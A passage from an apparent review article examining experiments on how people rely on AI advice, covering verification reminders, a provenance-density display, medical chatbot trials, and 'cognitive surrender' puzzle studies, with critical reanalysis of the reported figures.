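A similar note for a chatbot might say that it often invents references to recent research when it is not searching the web, which would fit Naser's findings. Someone would have to measure such weaknesses for each model and update the notes with each new version. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting the notes to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

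### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first or by making them wait. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such measures on decisions about nutrition and found that they could reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. But these measures may also make people reject more correct suggestions.

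In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three measures on both counts. Each of 400 Americans answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

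The table covers the logic questions, in cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

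Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice, both right and wrong. Implying the answer had a similar but somewhat more selective effect. The reminder worked best. People who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Bo and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, and they report that only the reminder improved it significantly.

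The evidence for this result is weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and it was one of a dozen comparisons on this outcome. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, because none is above 0.5 even where two groups had the same rate. If so, a two-sided test would give about 0.08. None of the interventions significantly changed how many logic questions people got right.

The reminder also did not help with the jars. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it. With the reminder, they followed helpful advice 74% of the time instead of 80%, and unhelpful advice 53% of the time instead of 61%. They told helpful from unhelpful advice about equally well with and without the reminder (d′ of 0.57 and 0.56). When the advice left out the final calculation, people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, at 45%. Some may have decided finishing the arithmetic was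 not worth the effort.

In Bo and colleagues' study, one simple warning may have helped on one of two tasks. Blanchard and colleagues cite the study as evidence that warnings change awareness more than behavior. That reading is odd, because Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness, and the warning improved behavior on the logic questions more than the other interventions did.

Participants had to answer alone first, which is a form of cognitive forcing. People who go straight to a chatbot have no answer of their own to compare with its advice, so the reminder might do less for them. Confidence was also a poor guide to when to stop checking. On the logic questions, it rose more after people had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice.

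### Showing how much of a text has support

Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the text about the Hua Dynasty, proposed showing readers how much evidence supports a text. Their display is a sidebar with a rating such as "High / Verified", a count of verified claims and the names of sources. They call the underlying score provenance density. To calculate it, software splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and computes

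D = (1 − P) × tanh( (1/5) × Σ S<sub>c</sub><sup>1.2</sup> )

Here S<sub>c</sub> is the total weight of the sources found for claim c, and P is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other when the model answers the same question five times. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If a text has five claims, each with one source of weight 1, and none of the model's answers contradict each other, the score is tanh(1), or 0.76. If 4 of the 10 pairs contradict each other, the score falls to 0.46.

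The formula gives the score two weaknesses. First, it adds up support without dividing by the number of claims, so adding five invented claims with no sources would leave the score at 0.76, although a reader could notice them from the sidebar's count. Second, a source's weight depends on its reputation and on how many of a claim's capitalized words appear in the search result, not on whether the source agrees with the claim. Take the sentence "In China, Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty introduced silk." A result from a reputable site that mentions "China", "Emperor" and "Dynasty" matches three of the five key words and gets a weight of (3/5)³, or 0.22, even if it names a different emperor and dynasty.

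The researchers tested the display on their 81 participants, but replaced the software's scores with ratings that were always correct. True texts had a high rating and false texts had an empty one.

| Display | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Provenance density | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Ratings ran from 0 to 10, so a gap of 4.15 is very large. But a sidebar that is always right comes close to telling people the answer. The topics also differed between the cells of the table, so some of the gaps may come from the texts.

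The real score was barely better than guessing in the test on 200 answers, with an AUC of 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. If a display showed only "high" or "low", true texts would get a "high" reading only 7 percentage points more often than false ones. If readers judged by the display alone, the gap in their ratings would be about 0.07 × 4.15, or 0.3 points. They would also give high ratings to many false texts because the display showed "high" for them.

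The researchers have tested the display with people, but they tested the score separately, without people. The results support building a more accurate score but give little reason to use this one. Calculating the score also took 17 to 26 seconds per answer on average, which is slow for a chat.

### What users know

Warnings and displays can prompt doubt, but people also need enough knowledge to act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them to decide what care to seek and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

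When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, less often than people without the models. The two groups chose the right level of care about equally often.

Much of this gap came from communication problems rather than from people believing errors. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. But people also had trouble judging the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

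If people listed only conditions the model suggested, these averages imply that they kept about 69% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its incorrect ones, for a d′ of about 0.33. That is close to the 0.26 for unaided logic advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment. The estimate is rough because people could also have listed their own conditions.

Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that the model had given someone else the opposite advice. One participant found an easy way to check the model's suggestions, apparently by holding back some details and later testing the suggestions against them. Newer models may ask better questions, but users would still have to judge the answer even if a model asked all the right ones.

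Medical training does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictional patients. The group whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did worse than the other group. Both groups had taken the AI training, so the trial does not show whether it helped.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. By contrast, Kıyak and colleagues' students rarely gave up a diagnosis they had already made. Having committed to an answer may have made them harder to mislead, but possibly also harder to correct.

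### Deadlines, rewards and habits

People may accept wrong answers even when they could work out the right ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the question. They used puzzles where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

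In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People who could consult it did so on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Confidence averaged 77.0% among people with access to the AI and 65.3% among those without it. It did not fall significantly when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

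The 79.8% overstates how much harm the AI did, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI and 31.5% when they had access to an AI that gave the wrong answer, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. They consulted the AI on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If its wrong answers had an effect only when people consulted it, the drop in those cases was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. That is a serious effect, but much smaller than 79.8% suggests. The experiment also recorded only people's answers, so some may have considered the AI's argument and found it convincing, rather than accepting its answer without thinking.

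Time pressure did not make people rely on the AI more. In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the AI slightly less often than people with no limit (49.9% versus 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). They also solved fewer puzzles, with or without the AI. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of the 30 seconds, so a deadline might have a different effect when the AI's answer is already on the screen.

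Rewards and feedback made a large difference. In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles with the AI's help. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

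People with rewards and feedback followed more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This was the largest such improvement among the experiments in this section that used an AI's actual answers. Some of it probably came from getting better at the puzzles themselves, since these people also did much better on a puzzle without AI (64.2% correct versus 42.4%). After a few corrections, people may learn that the obvious answer is usually wrong. The group with rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

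The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the money and how much from the feedback. In Marcoccia and colleagues' last film quiz, money without feedback helped, but people who saw the AI's advice still got most answers wrong. Feedback may be more useful on puzzles, where people can rework the solution. People also get feedback less often in everyday life. Although a programmer finds out at once when code crashes, a teacher who puts Empress Zhilian on a worksheet may never hear that she is fictional.

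Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues recorded 77 people using a model to answer quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips, with false information planted in its replies. People who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to ask for help without first reading the task carefully. They also sometimes hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway. A warning that only raises doubt would do little for people who already have doubts, but an easier way to check might help.
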